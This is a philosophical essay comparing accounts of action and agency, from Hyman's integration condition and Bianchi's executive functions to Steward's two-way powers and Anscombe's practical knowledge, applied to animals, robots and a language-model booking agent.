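If acid acts, so does a heart, because a heart causes blood to move. So when a woman walks to work, both she and her heart act, and the definition of action doesn't settle which changes are her doing. In 1998, Alvarez and Hyman thought that parts of the body, not the person, cause the brain events that make an arm rise. They were unsure whether the same is true of muscle contractions.

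Hyman later proposed a general condition. As Bianchi states it, a change is the human being's own doing only if it results from an interaction between the motor and cognitive systems whose function is to serve the ends of the organism as a whole. The movements of the woman's legs meet this condition, so the walking is her own doing, but her heartbeat does not and is attributed to her heart.

Hyman develops the idea with the example of a spider. Spinning a web involves the silk glands, which are specially adapted for the job. It also requires complex interaction with the spider's surroundings, so the sensory and motor systems have to work together, along with the metabolism that keeps the spider alive. Hyman therefore suggests attributing the web to the spider as a whole. For human beings he widens "sensory" to "cognitive", because the systems behind people's intellectual and emotional lives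 also contribute to what they do.

On this model, a single person's agency resembles the agency of a group. A university can award degrees through the combined work of its professors, offices and exam boards, although none of them has that power alone. Hyman describes a human being as a highly integrated colony of cells, with no inner self or will that acts on behalf of the rest. This is one answer to McAdam's question of how the whole can make a movement that a part causes.

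The condition deliberately leaves out intention. People duck to avoid a blow, shift their weight to keep their balance, talk in their sleep and burst out laughing. Hyman counts all of these as things the person does, and he thinks they refute the idea that intention separates what a person does from what her parts do.

### Burge on primitive agency

Tyler Burge reaches a similar condition from biology. He wants an account of primitive agency, which requires no beliefs or intentions and probably extends to single-celled organisms. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, quotes his description of action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that issues from its "central behavioral capacities". A single-celled paramecium turns its body so that the side with its gullet faces the food, and Burge counts its eating as an action. He doesn't count the transfer of proteins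 through its membranes, because that doesn't involve the behaviour of the whole organism.

Burge's condition excludes some behavior of whole animals as well as the activity of their parts. Shivering keeps an animal warm, but Burge says it is not normally an action because the animal's central capacities don't coordinate it. He says the same of coughing and sneezing. He also denies that a deer acts when it freezes in a car's headlights, because he thinks the function of freezing is to shut those capacities down.

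Pollon objects that Burge's account depends on these central capacities, yet Burge never explains what they are in a creature without a nervous system. In larger animals, Burge links them roughly to control by the central nervous system. The nearest counterpart in a paramecium is the cell nucleus, but the nucleus helps regulate virtually every process in the cell. If control by the nucleus were enough to make a process an action, Burge could no longer distinguish action from mere behaviour.

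Burge says he is offering examples and a rough guide, not a definition. Pollon answers that the account is then compatible with any biological finding, and is therefore trivial. This criticism seems too harsh, because the contrast between eating and protein transfer is clear even without a theory of it. But a rough guide is little help with disputed cases such as machines.

Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. Simple organisms such as the alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia* respond to several features of their surroundings, which often favour moving in different directions, and move towards the best place overall. Pollon takes this to be the basic form of agency. An experimenter could look for it by changing one feature at a time and seeing whether the organism settles on a new compromise between them.

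### Silent calculation and the motor system

Things people do in their heads are a problem for Hyman's condition. Someone who works out a sum silently has done something, but the motor system doesn't seem to be involved. Bianchi gives this example, along with imagining a sunset and inferring that a theory of justice is false. In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman had set such cases aside, leaving open whether running through a tune in one's head is an action. He can't set them aside here, because his condition applies to everything a human being does.

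A defender of Hyman could say that the motor system contributes more to thought than people realise. Seeing a hammer or reading the word "hand" activates it. People with Parkinson's disease are slow to imagine movements as well as to make them, and when people imagine speaking, their speech muscles contract slightly. Bianchi replies that the activation may be a by-product of the thinking. People with apraxia, a disorder that affects the planning of movements, don't necessarily have difficulty with concepts. The experiments also mostly concern thoughts about movement, and it is hard to see what motor information would correspond to justice or patience. Bianchi adds that the idea of a fully paralysed person who still acts mentally is coherent.

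If we would still credit the woman with her sum after learning that her motor system had been idle, then the motor system isn't what makes the sum her doing. Bianchi doesn't need to prove that anyone has ever done a sum without using their motor system. None of this proves it, since a paralysed person's brain may still have working motor areas.

The obvious repair is to drop the motor system and say that a mental action is the person's own when it results from the joint operation of the metabolic and cognitive systems. Bianchi argues that this weaker condition counts far too much as action. When someone looks at a red ball, the brain combines the ball's colour and shape into the perception of a single object. This is a cognitive process, but the person doesn't do it. Similarly, if a friend's remark upsets a man, his cognitive system interprets the remark and helps to produce the distress,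 so the condition implies that he upset himself, even though he seems to have been passive.

Fear raises the same problem for Hyman's original condition. Seeing a snake causes changes in both cognitive and motor systems, including a readiness to run, but the frightened person doesn't bring these changes about. Hyman could answer that the joint operation of these systems is necessary but not sufficient for a person's action. That would handle the snake case, but he would then need to explain what else is required, and the silent sum would still be a counterexample to the claim that joint operation is necessary.

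### Integration by executive functions

Bianchi's remedy is to specify what does the integrating. Psychologists call the processes that coordinate a mind's other systems "executive functions" and usually sort them into three groups. Working memory keeps information available during a task. Inhibition suppresses distractions and unsuitable responses. Cognitive flexibility activates the abilities that a task needs and reconfigures them when the task changes.

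Bianchi borrows an example from Denis Buehler, in which someone looks for a robin. Flexibility helps put a visual representation of a robin into working memory. Working memory keeps the representation active, which keeps the search directed at robins. Flexibility also activates relevant memories and the capacity to shift the eyes, while inhibition screens out noises and other distractions. Bianchi proposes that an action belongs to the human being as a whole when it results from the executive system integrating the operations of other systems in this way.

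Doing a sum silently now counts as an action, because mental arithmetic requires working memory and complex calculations also require suppressing distractions. Walking and talking count too. Heartbeats, knee reflexes and the binding of colour and shape do not, because executive functions don't generate them. Becoming upset is less clear. A man who goes over a hurtful remark all evening is using working memory, so Bianchi can say that he is upsetting himself. But if executive processes also contribute to his initial hurt, the condition would count that as his action too, and only psychological research could rule out that contribution.

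Until about twenty years ago, most researchers rejected the idea of a central executive system, partly because it looked like a little person inside the head. If the system were such a person, Bianchi's account would explain a person's agency by assuming another agent. Buehler argues that recent research has removed this worry, because the system's capacities differ from the capacities of the whole person that it is supposed to explain.

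Bianchi argues that executive processes are not just intentions under another name, because many are unconscious and those at the top of the hierarchy need not be intentions. Even if every human action did result from an intention, that wouldn't show that the intention is what makes it the person's action. Hyman similarly argues that if every human act happened to be selfish, selfishness still wouldn't be what made it an act.

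This is a fair defence, but the proposal moves closer to the views that Hyman wanted to avoid. Executive functions set goals and keep behaviour directed at them, so on Bianchi's account a person's actions involve something like an aim, even if they don't involve an intention. This affects Hyman's examples of action without intention. Bianchi explains ducking with the example of a boxer, who is already watching his opponent and ignoring the crowd, but someone who ducks an unexpected ball has no such task. Bianchi also attributes expressions of emotion to executive control, but people often burst out laughing because inhibition has failed. And Hyman counted some of the uncontrolled things people do in pathological states of mind as actions, whereas for Bianchi whether they count depends on the pathology. The condition that excludes feature binding may therefore exclude some of these cases as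 well.

Bianchi cites evidence that some birds and crocodilians have something that works like the human executive system. Plants don't, since photosynthesis goes on in each cell without central coordination. Bianchi doesn't say whether the spider has one. Even if it doesn't, it may still act, because Bianchi offers the condition only for agents with a hierarchical organisation. An anarchist commune has no executive committee, so if it can act as a whole, something else must explain how.

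Bianchi regards this limit as a strength because it reflects a real difference between kinds of agent. The drawback is that the absence of executive functions shows only that an unfamiliar system isn't an agent of the human kind, and the system could still be an agent of another kind.

### From action to intentional action

On Hyman's view, a sleeper who pulls up the blanket acts, but not intentionally. According to Alvarez and Hyman, human beings differ from acid because they can choose whether to exercise a power, and can choose for reasons. Hyman's 2015 book *Action, Knowledge, and Will* distinguishes four dimensions of human action, according to Andrei Buckareff's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The physical dimension includes agents, powers and causation; the psychological includes desire, aim and intention; the ethical includes voluntariness and choice; and the intellectual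 includes reasons, knowledge and belief. An account of intentional action needs at least the psychological concepts, and an account of acting for a reason also needs the intellectual ones.

Other defenders of the powers view set more demanding conditions for human action. Bianchi reports that Mayr takes human actions to be exercises of abilities to act intentionally. In later work, Alvarez takes them to be exercises of two-way powers, as Helen Steward does. Goldwasser (2024), in *A Powers Framework for Mental Action*, applies a related idea to inferring, imagining and remembering. On this account, mental actions are intelligent because they express mental habits and skills that people have shaped through practice.

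Davidson's argument from "because" is still a challenge for all of these views. Larry wanted both a haircut and a cream soda, but went to the barber's only for the haircut. The powers view implies that Larry himself caused his legs to move, but that would be true whichever reason he acted on. Alvarez and Hyman leave open whether explanations of voluntary actions are causal. If they are, the powers view will need to include something like Davidson's account of reasons in its account of agents. If they aren't, it will need another way to explain cases like Larry's.

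A cat that catches a sparrow easily meets the conditions for action. It causes a change, its senses and muscles work together, and as a mammal it presumably has executive functions. Whether it catches the bird intentionally depends on whether it has aims and can act for reasons, and none of these conditions determines that.

### A thermostat, a robot and an agent with no body

Hyman and Bianchi allow that artefacts can be agents, but they don't analyse any of these three machines. Burge's condition is about organisms. Any verdict on the machines therefore has to be inferred from conditions designed for other cases.

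A thermostat causes a circuit to close, so on the basic definition it acts. Hyman counts synthetic detergent as an agent, so being an artefact doesn't disqualify the thermostat, although other Aristotelians deny that artefacts are substances. Its sensor and switch also work together, much as a spider's senses and legs do. Whether this is integration in Hyman's sense depends on what "ends" means. The thermostat isn't integrated if the parts must serve the ends of an organism, but if a designer's purpose is enough, it acts as a whole, in a very simple way. It has no executive functions, and it neither chooses nor has reasons, so on the powers view it can be an agent but does nothing intentionally.

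A warehouse robot might find a box with its camera, plan a route, steer around a fallen crate and bring the box back. Such a robot has clear counterparts to cognitive and motor systems, and they work together. It has no metabolism. Hyman includes metabolism among the systems whose integration marks human agency, but he gives no argument that every agent needs one. The robot might also meet Bianchi's condition if its software keeps the target in memory, ignores irrelevant objects and switches plans when a route is blocked.

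Extending Burge's condition to the robot would raise a new form of Pollon's objection about the nucleus. One processor may control both the robot's cooling fan and its wheels, so central control alone wouldn't separate what the robot does from what goes on inside it. Pollon's test handles this case better, because a robot that weighs its battery level against the distance to the box and the traffic in the aisle balances competing demands in its movements, while its fan does not.

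The booking agent has no body, so on a literal reading of Hyman's condition nothing it does could be the doing of the whole system. But if a woman can act without using her motor system when she does a sum silently, the lack of one doesn't by itself prevent the booking agent from acting. Its tools may also be a fair substitute for limbs, since through them it causes a seat to become unavailable and money to leave an account.

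On this view, it also doesn't matter that the traveller set the system going. Hyman points out that people say Louis XIV built Versailles, though others did the work. Likewise, the traveller and the system can both have booked the flight. Alvarez and Hyman also argue that a thing can be an agent even if something else always causes it to act. So a program that only does what people made it do can still be acting, though perhaps not by choice.

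Bianchi's condition is harder to apply. The booking agent keeps the traveller's request and the list of fares in its accumulated text, rejects the flight that lands too late, and changes its plan when a fare sells out. These look like working memory, inhibition and flexibility. But in humans, executive functions integrate other systems, such as perception, memory and motor control. The booking agent may have no separate systems to integrate, since a single network may do the remembering, rejecting and switching in the same computation. Determining whether it contains anything like an executive system therefore requires evidence about its internal workings, not just its behaviour.

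## The view that animals settle what their bodies do

Hyman and Alvarez say that acid acts when it dissolves zinc. Helen Steward thinks this stretches the word "acts". In *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, she argues that people apply the idea of acting first to animals and then extend it to the livelier parts of inanimate nature. In her example of rusting, we say that water and oxygen act on iron, but we could just as well say that the iron acts on them. Rust forms when the three substances meet, and none of them could have done anything else.

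Steward developed her view in her 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, which argues that the concept of an agent grows out of the concept of an animal. As Breidenbach points out in *Action, Animacy, and Substance Causation*, this doesn't imply that every animal is an agent or that every agent is an animal. Steward gives four marks of an agent. It can move at least some parts of something we are inclined to think of as its body. It is a centre of some form of subjectivity. It has at least rudimentary intentional states, such as trying, wanting and perceiving. And it settles some of its body's movements, meaning those movements aren't just the inevitable consequences of what went before.

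A cow that sees fresh grass, wants it and walks over to it plausibly has all four marks, whether or not it has beliefs in Davidson's sense. The cow's desire does not have to cause each of its steps. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, points to people who absent-mindedly scratch an itch or fiddle with their jewellery. They may not intend these movements or even want to make them, yet the movements are theirs, just as the walking spider's steps are its own.

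Settling is therefore a condition on action in general, and intentional action requires more. Steward finds it natural to say that a cow runs at a dog because she wants to protect her young, which would be acting for a reason. But a bird building its first nest may not know what the nest is for, so it is doubtful that the bird intends to build one, though it might still pick up a piece of moss on purpose.

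### Settling and two-way powers

To settle something, in Steward's sense, is to make events go one way at a moment when they could have gone another. Steward's *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (2020) gives the example of a seated person. She can stand up, which adds a series of bodily movements to the course of events, or she can let events go differently and stay put or perhaps kneel. She needn't deliberate or make a conscious choice. Steward thinks animals settle things in this way at every point in their waking lives.

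For Steward, an agent's powers are therefore two-way: it can act or not act, even given everything that has happened up to that point. Water has only a one-way power to dissolve copper sulphate, because in the right conditions it can't do anything else. Instinct limits what an animal can settle but leaves many details open. A cow can't decide to give up grazing, but it can decide where to take its next mouthful. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward describes a jumping spider, *Portia*, that failed to tempt another spider out of its web, disappeared for about an hour and then swung down on it from a rock above.

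Steward infers that agency is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If events had fixed by breakfast that the cow would turn left at noon, the cow would have nothing left to settle at noon. Many philosophers have argued that determinism would rule out free will, but Steward's claim is much stronger. As Clarke explains in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, it implies that a deterministic world would contain no agents, so nobody in it would dance, make a decision or scratch their head.

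This is a lot to derive from the idea of settling. A judge's ruling settles a dispute, and we would hardly deny this if we learned that the judge's training and temperament had made the ruling inevitable. In this ordinary sense, a cow in a deterministic world could settle which way it goes. Steward needs a stricter sense, in which nothing can settle a matter that earlier events have fixed.

Karin Boxer, in *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013), agrees with Steward that the causal theory is wrong and that wholes can affect their parts, but argues that someone can accept both points and still think agency is compatible with determinism. Christian List, who defends a functional view, holds that agents can have alternatives at the psychological level even if the underlying physics is deterministic. Steward conceded in her *Response to Kim Frost* (2013) that compatibilism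 has more sophisticated forms than the one she attacked in her book.

Steward also argues from powers at particular times. A woman has the power to stand up at noon and the power to sit down at noon. If these were both one-way powers and the conditions for both were in place, she would have to do both at once, which is impossible. But ordinary objects can have opposed one-way powers without contradiction. A nail between two magnets can move either way, and it moves towards whichever pulls harder. A compatibilist can likewise say that the woman acts on whichever desire is stronger. Steward acknowledges that compatibilists have such replies, so the argument can persuade only people who already find them unsatisfactory.

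Kim Frost has asked whether two-way powers are a distinct kind of power. If a single description, such as "acting or refraining", covers both outcomes, the power seems to be a one-way power to do whatever the description says. If no description covers both, there seem to be two separate one-way powers. Steward replies that the power to sing has only one kind of exercise, singing, but is two-way because someone who has the power and the opportunity may either sing or not. This answers Frost, but it relies entirely on the claim that the singer could do either with everything else the same.

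The *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue on two-way powers describes a difficulty with that claim. On a view like Steward's, the agent determines what happens, although nothing guarantees beforehand that the agent will. Thomas Pink argues that no cause works like this, because a cause either makes its effect inevitable or leaves it undetermined. Vanessa Carr argues more broadly that no kind of determination does. To solve this, Carr proposes that an action guarantees its result because the result, such as the arm's rising, is part of the action or identical to it. This saves two-way powers, but they are no longer powers to cause something, whereas Steward thinks they are.

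### The whirlpool

Steward argues that even if nothing beforehand fixes whether the cow turns left, the turn is not an accident that befalls it, because the cow as a whole makes its parts move. Like Hyman, she appeals to integration, but in her account it allows a whole animal to affect the processes in its own cells and nerves. Philosophers call this top-down causation.

Breidenbach explains that Steward uses a whirlpool as a model. Water molecules enter, circle and leave, but opposing currents sustain the whirlpool whichever molecules are in it. Steward argues that to understand why it persists, we have to look at these large-scale forces rather than at how each arrangement of molecules produces the next. The whirlpool could do nothing if its molecules did nothing, but its overall motion governs where they go.

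An opponent will say that each molecule is where it is because of earlier collisions, and that all these collisions together explain the whirlpool. Steward replies that they leave a coincidence unexplained. She borrows an example from Aristotle, in which a man goes to a well just when robbers are there, and they kill him. His going and the robbers' presence each have an explanation, but perhaps nothing explains why they were there at the same time. We can accept this about a chance meeting, but not about a vast number of molecules circling in step. A separate history for each molecule doesn't explain how they all came to be coordinated, and citing an earlier arrangement of the molecules only raises the same question about that arrangement.

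Steward also denies that each arrangement of molecules makes the next one inevitable. Following Anscombe, she distinguishes conditions that are enough for something to happen from conditions that make anything else impossible. She admits that if each arrangement did make the next one inevitable, there would be no room for top-down causation.

The puzzle of coincidence doesn't show that there is such a gap. A detailed enough simulation of the molecules, starting with two opposing currents, would presumably produce a whirlpool without any extra rule making them circle. Describing the whirlpool may explain the pattern better than listing the collisions, even if the collisions fully determine it. Breidenbach is sympathetic to Steward but ends with a similar doubt. The puzzle may show only that the arrangement needs some explanation, and the whole need not be what caused it.

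### Kim's objection

Jaegwon Kim argued that top-down causation is circular. He was criticizing the theory of emergent properties, according to which a complex thing has new properties that can affect the parts they come from. If the parts produce a mental property and that property alters the parts at the same moment, each depends on the other. Steward's theory is about wholes rather than emergent properties, but Breidenbach thinks it faces a similar problem, because the parts make the whole exist and the whole in turn is responsible for their being its parts.

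Someone could avoid the circle by denying that the molecules have any causal influence on the whirlpool, on the grounds that it doesn't need any particular molecule. Breidenbach rejects this because the whirlpool stops existing if the water boils or freezes, so it matters what its parts are.

Breidenbach prefers to build on Steward's view that there are several kinds of cause. For Steward, substances move things, events make things happen, and facts make a difference to what happens. Breidenbach adds constituents, which are causes in that they make up a whole. A whirlpool is made up of molecules and also arranges them. Likewise, a cat slinking towards a mouse consists of its muscles and nerves and also governs how they move. The causation is not circular, because making up and arranging are different relations.

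This seems to answer the charge of circularity, especially since arranging takes time. The whirlpool's motion now affects where the molecules will be next, not where they already are. But it doesn't answer Kim's other charge, that the whole is redundant. If the present arrangement of the molecules accounts for where they go next, there is nothing left for the whirlpool to cause. Breidenbach and Sadasivan (2025), in *Quantum Action and Substance Causation*, quote Kim's complaint that a successful explanation relieves our puzzlement, whereas too many explanations bring it back until we know how they are related. Steward can avoid redundancy if the lower-level explanation is incomplete, but that again requires that the molecules, or the cow's neurons, not fully determine what happens next.

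### Breidenbach against mental causes and bodily effects

Breidenbach thinks causal theorists go wrong by dividing an action into a mental cause and a bodily effect. Wittgenstein asked what remains of my raising my arm once we take away the arm's going up. Causal theorists answer that the right kind of mental cause remains. This answer implies that the movement could be the same even if a scientist had disconnected my control of the arm and raised it artificially.

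Breidenbach traces this picture to Descartes, who thought of the human body as a machine of bones, nerves and muscles that would make many of the same movements without a mind. Davidson didn't believe in a separate soul, but Breidenbach argues that he kept Descartes's division in his theory of action. The picture fits badly with ordinary behaviour. Steward suggests noticing all the movements we make in ten minutes, such as crossing our legs or touching our faces. Few of them seem to follow a decision or an intention, and Steward sees no good reason to insist that they all must.

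The division also creates a problem about how the mind can affect the body. If every bodily movement has a complete physical cause, a desire seems to contribute nothing. The causal theorist can say that physical states of the brain realise the desire, but then those states seem to cause the movement by themselves. This is a serious problem for the causal view, but it has the same form as Kim's charge that wholes are redundant, so Breidenbach needs to answer it too.

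Breidenbach holds that the cat itself causes its movements. An opponent may say this is shorthand for a relation between two events, the cat's catching sight of the mouse and its chasing the mouse. Breidenbach replies that we can't understand the longer version unless we already understand that the cat does something, and concludes that causation by substances, such as the cat, is more basic than all other kinds. Steward treats substances as only one kind of cause among several, but Breidenbach thinks Steward's theory needs the stronger claim.

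This argument shows at most that we can't describe the events without mentioning the cat's activity. It doesn't show what that activity consists of. People had to recognise lightning before they could explain it as an electrical discharge, but it is still an electrical discharge.

Davidson raised a different objection, which Breidenbach and Sadasivan also discuss. He said that saying an agent caused her own action explains nothing. If we ask why a driver left the main road, it doesn't help much to hear that she caused herself to leave it. Breidenbach can accept this, because on Breidenbach's view events can explain actions without causing them in the primary sense. On this view, the driver turned off because she noticed a sign for a scenic route, but she herself was the primary cause of the turn.

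### Buckareff's cheaper two-way powers

In *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, Buckareff accepts that people making decisions think of themselves as having two-way powers, but denies that these are a fundamental kind of power. Some powers are derivative, meaning that a thing has them because of the powers of its parts and the relations between those parts. Sodium bicarbonate, for example, can neutralise acid because of the powers of its atoms and the bonds between them. Buckareff argues that a two-way power is likewise a combination of one-way powers.

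In Buckareff's example, a dinner party host offers Soren cherry pie. Soren craves it but also wants to avoid empty calories. At first, the opposing powers of these desires are in balance. Then the smell and look of the pie tip the balance, and he decides to eat it. If the pie had been old, or if he had felt too full, he would have decided against it. Buckareff holds that it is still up to Soren what he does, because Soren is the integrated system that all these powers make up.

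The best argument for this account is that it gives reasons a clear role. Steward says reasons influence agents without determining what they do. Buckareff compares this with the view of the medieval philosopher William of Auvergne, who thought of the will as a king and reason as a counsellor whose advice the king may ignore. If the king's decision is independent of the advice, the advice doesn't explain it. Steward can reply that "he was craving it" explains why Soren ate the pie even if he could have declined. But she can't explain why he ate it rather than declining, since he might have declined with everything else exactly the same.

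Buckareff also argues that irreducible two-way powers lead to dualism, since they would be non-physical properties, and anything with such properties would be at least partly non-physical. This argument is less convincing, because Steward could reply that a power can be physical even if it belongs to a whole animal and doesn't reduce to the powers of its parts.

Steward would mainly object that the reduction leaves Soren nothing to settle. If we hold fixed the pie, its smell and all his desires, the balance is fixed too. Buckareff takes no position on whether causes necessitate their effects, so the decision might still be open, but the theory doesn't require it to be. According to Buckareff, Soren has the power to decline as long as some of his powers, however weak, are directed at declining. Buckareff adds that Steward similarly allows that a person can have the power to do something even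 if their own wants and principles rule it out.

Buckareff doesn't discuss machines, but the reduction would make it easier for them to qualify. If a machine's internal states pulled it towards different options and it acted on the strongest pull, it would have something like Soren's constellation of powers.

### The paramecium and the self-driving car

Burge counts a paramecium's eating as an action, but Steward doubts that a paramecium acts at all. Experiments from the 1920s onwards found that the direction it swims in depends on a fairly small number of factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. Steward wouldn't be surprised if such factors made its movements almost entirely predictable. In that case, she thinks, it wouldn't settle what its body does, just as an unconscious person falling from a building doesn't settle how they fall. It would belong with robots and self-driving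 cars, whose movements result from their programmes interacting with their surroundings.

Being alive is therefore not enough for agency on Steward's view, and neither is being complicated. A self-driving car responds to far more features of its surroundings than a paramecium does, but if its programme and surroundings together determine its movements, it has nothing to settle.

Steward's tentative verdict on the paramecium relies too much on prediction. Someone who orders the same lunch every day is easy to predict but may still be able to order something else. Steward needs evidence that the water and the cell's internal state leave no other movement possible.

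The case against ordinary computers is stronger. A thermostat has a one-way power to close its circuit when the room gets cold, and engineers design digital circuits so that each state, together with the input, fixes the next. Yet a program explains why millions of transistors switch in coordination, much as the whirlpool explains why its molecules move together. This suggests that a whole can organise its parts, and explain why they work together, without leaving open what happens next.

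### Sampling and choosing

Language models may seem to be an exception because they sample tokens randomly, so the same request can produce different answers. Someone might suggest that this randomness provides the openness Steward requires.

In most systems, however, the randomness is only apparent. The software computes its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so restoring the same seed and the same state of the whole system will produce the same output. Engineers could replace the formula with a truly random physical process, such as radioactive decay, and then nothing beforehand would determine which token came next.

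Steward once thought that radium had two-way powers, because an atom may or may not emit a particle at a given time, but she withdrew this view in 2020. Water has the power to dissolve salt at noon, because if someone adds salt at noon, the water will begin to dissolve it. But nobody can do anything to make a radium atom emit a particle at noon. If it does emit one then, this has nothing to do with what the atom was like at noon, so the atom isn't exercising a power to emit at that time. Steward still thinks that radium settles certain matters, but not by exercising a two-way power. The same reasoning applies to a device that uses radioactive decay to pick a token.

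Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming that freedom requires openness. Developers can adjust how a system samples. A "temperature" setting makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, other settings exclude all but the most likely tokens, and in greedy decoding the software takes the most probable token every time. Keshet argues that none of this amounts to choosing, because randomness "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". On this view, an agent is free in the sense that matters for responsibility only if it responds to reasons and regards its actions as its own, and randomness wouldn't give a system either capacity.

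The booking agent supports Keshet's point about randomness. With greedy decoding, it could still reject the flight that lands too late and switch to another fare when the cheapest sells out. Its most agent-like behaviour therefore doesn't depend on sampling. If the network gave two fares equal probability, sampling would choose between them at random, regardless of price or arrival time.

A critic could say that the same may be true of a cow, whose brain might combine orderly processing with random noise. Steward would answer that the whole cow, not the noise, settles what it does. The larger system could therefore still choose even if its random component doesn't.

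Keshet's other arguments against the larger system are less secure. Keshet compares a language model to a thermometer, whose display is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet also says that models learn statistical patterns by predicting the next token, and that sampling plays no part in their training. This is true of the first stage of training, but reinforcement learning uses answers the model has sampled. Keshet argues that even models trained to reason step by step select among options by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising reasons as reasons. But we can't infer from a network's output of probabilities whether it represents reasons along the way. Keshet's standard is also meant for moral responsibility. A cat that can't regard its actions as commitments would fail it too, but could still settle when to pounce.

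Steward's theory doesn't clearly rule out every machine. She now suggests that only living things have two-way powers, because life brings much that is new and might also bring a new kind of power. She presents this as an idea to explore, and gives no argument that a robot with a body, a point of view, wants and truly open movements would lack such a power. The booking agent is a much weaker candidate, since it has no obvious body and it is doubtful that it has a point of view.

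### Whether animals are determined too

Descartes was impressed by a mechanical statue of Neptune that threatened visitors with its trident when they stepped on a hidden button. He thought animals were natural automata of the same general kind, though much more splendid. He exempted human beings because they had souls, but many philosophers now think human beings are mechanisms too. If they are right, neurons fix the movements of cows and people as surely as circuits fix the movements of a car, and on Steward's view neither cows nor people ever act.

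In an interview published as Steward and Law, in *Free Will*, Steward accepts that she is a physical thing and that the laws of physics apply to her. She denies that those laws dictate what she does and says there is no good reason to think they do more than constrain it. We can predict a billiard ball's path across a table, but only if nobody picks the ball up, no earthquake splits the table and no lamp falls on it. Steward thinks it is a mistake to infer from small "oases of predictability" like this that the whole universe is predictable.

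Stephen Law suggests an inductive argument for determinism. When a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers often discover that it is being pulled by another planet, which obeys the same laws. Perhaps we should expect the same of everything else. Steward replies that planets are unusually orderly. In an example from Nancy Cartwright, someone lets go of a banknote in St Mark's Square. Even a person who knew the speed and direction of the wind could give only a range of probabilities for where it would land.

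The banknote example shows that we can't predict everything, but it doesn't show that more than one outcome is possible. Tiny differences in the air might fix exactly where the note lands. Steward is right that nobody has established determinism, and many physicists think that quantum events are truly random. But her theory requires the movements of whole animals to be open, and nobody has shown that they are. Nor can anyone test this by returning a cow to exactly the same state, as a programmer can with software, and seeing whether it turns the other way.

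According to the *AJP Book Note* on her book, Steward argues that agency is incompatible with determinism and concludes from this that determinism is false. But if physicists did establish determinism, few people would conclude that no cat had ever stalked a bird. They would be more likely to conclude that stalking a bird doesn't require the kind of openness Steward describes. If that is right, a weaker sense of settling is enough for agency, and Steward can't exclude the self-driving car merely because its programme and surroundings fix what it does. She would have to argue that it lacks subjectivity, or that it doesn't really want or perceive anything.

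## The view that intentional action requires practical knowledge

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional partly because the agent has a kind of knowledge of it, which she called practical knowledge. She began with what people can say about their actions. Someone sawing a plank can normally tell you that they are sawing it, and why, without watching their arms to find out. On Helen Steward's view, by contrast, a cow can settle where to take its next mouthful without being able to say anything about it.

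### The question "Why?"

According to Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person didn't know they were doing the thing, as when a man turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar.

People can also reject the question when they know what they did. In one of Anscombe's examples, someone knocks a cup off a table because he saw a face at the window and jumped. He can explain this without having observed himself, but his explanation gives a cause of the movement, which Anscombe calls a mental cause, and not a reason for it. But someone who is doodling and answers "no particular reason" has accepted the question, so the doodling is intentional even though it has no further purpose.

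### The man at the pump

Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house are the leaders of a murderous government. The man is moving his arm up and down to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people in the house. Anscombe holds that he is performing one action with four descriptions, each giving the means to the next.

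Other true descriptions do not belong in this series. The man is also casting a shadow on the rockery and making the pump click, but he isn't pumping to cast the shadow, and the shadow doesn't help him poison anyone.

Anscombe then changes the story so that the man knows about the poison but doesn't care, and pumps because it is his job and he wants his wages. He knows that he is supplying the house with poisoned water, but he doesn't do that intentionally. So knowing that one is doing something isn't enough to make it intentional. One must also be doing it as an end or as a means to an end.

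The man needn't have worked any of this out beforehand. Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* gives the example of Vashti, who is cracking an egg to make a soufflé. She may never have thought through these steps, but she is moving her hand because she is cracking an egg, and she is cracking an egg because she is making a soufflé. This "because" connects a means with its end, rather than an effect with an earlier cause, as in "the tree fell because someone cut it".

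Davidson's argument from "because" applies here too. Suppose the man at the pump wants both his wages and the deaths of the people in the house, but is pumping for only one of these reasons. Something must make that true. Anscombe relies largely on what he would say, though she allows that he might lie and that his answer must fit the rest of what he does. If he keeps pumping after hearing that the house is empty, we should doubt that he was pumping to poison anyone. This is a sensible way to find out his reason, but a causal theorist will say it works only because reasons are causes.

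### Knowing without looking

People usually know whether their legs are crossed without looking or working it out from sensations. Anscombe thinks they know in a similar way, "without observation", what they are intentionally doing. It is hard to accept that a man pumping water into a tank some distance away knows in this way that he is filling it, because a pipe may have burst.

Anscombe holds that a man filling a tank knows without observation that he is filling it, not only that he is trying to. She dismisses as "a mad account" the view that he knows only what he is trying to do and finds out the rest by looking. On that view, his real action would be something inside him, and he would discover that the tank was filling much as a bystander would. She says instead, "I do what happens." Someone writing with their eyes shut knows what they are writing, and opening their eyes only helps them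 make sure the words are legible.

That seems plausible for writing a familiar sentence but less so for surgery, since a surgeon would soon lose track of what she was doing if she shut her eyes. Schwenkler therefore gives up the claim that practical knowledge must be independent of perception. A human agent always works on material that is already there, so she may have to perceive it to know what she is doing, and she can be wrong. For Schwenkler, such knowledge is practical because the agent uses it to guide what she is doing.

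### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe explains the difference between practical knowledge and ordinary knowledge with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists might end up identical. But if both say "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and can't be corrected by changing his list, while the detective's mistake is in the record.

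Ordinary knowledge, like the detective's record, has to match facts that exist independently of it, whereas practical knowledge is more like the shopper's list. Anscombe borrows a phrase from Thomas Aquinas and calls practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". Schwenkler and several other interpreters take this to mean that the knowledge is the action's formal cause, or its form in Aristotle's sense. On this reading, Vashti's hand movements, the egg and the bowl make up a single action because she understands them as part of making a soufflé. Schwenkler adds that her understanding must affect what her hands do.

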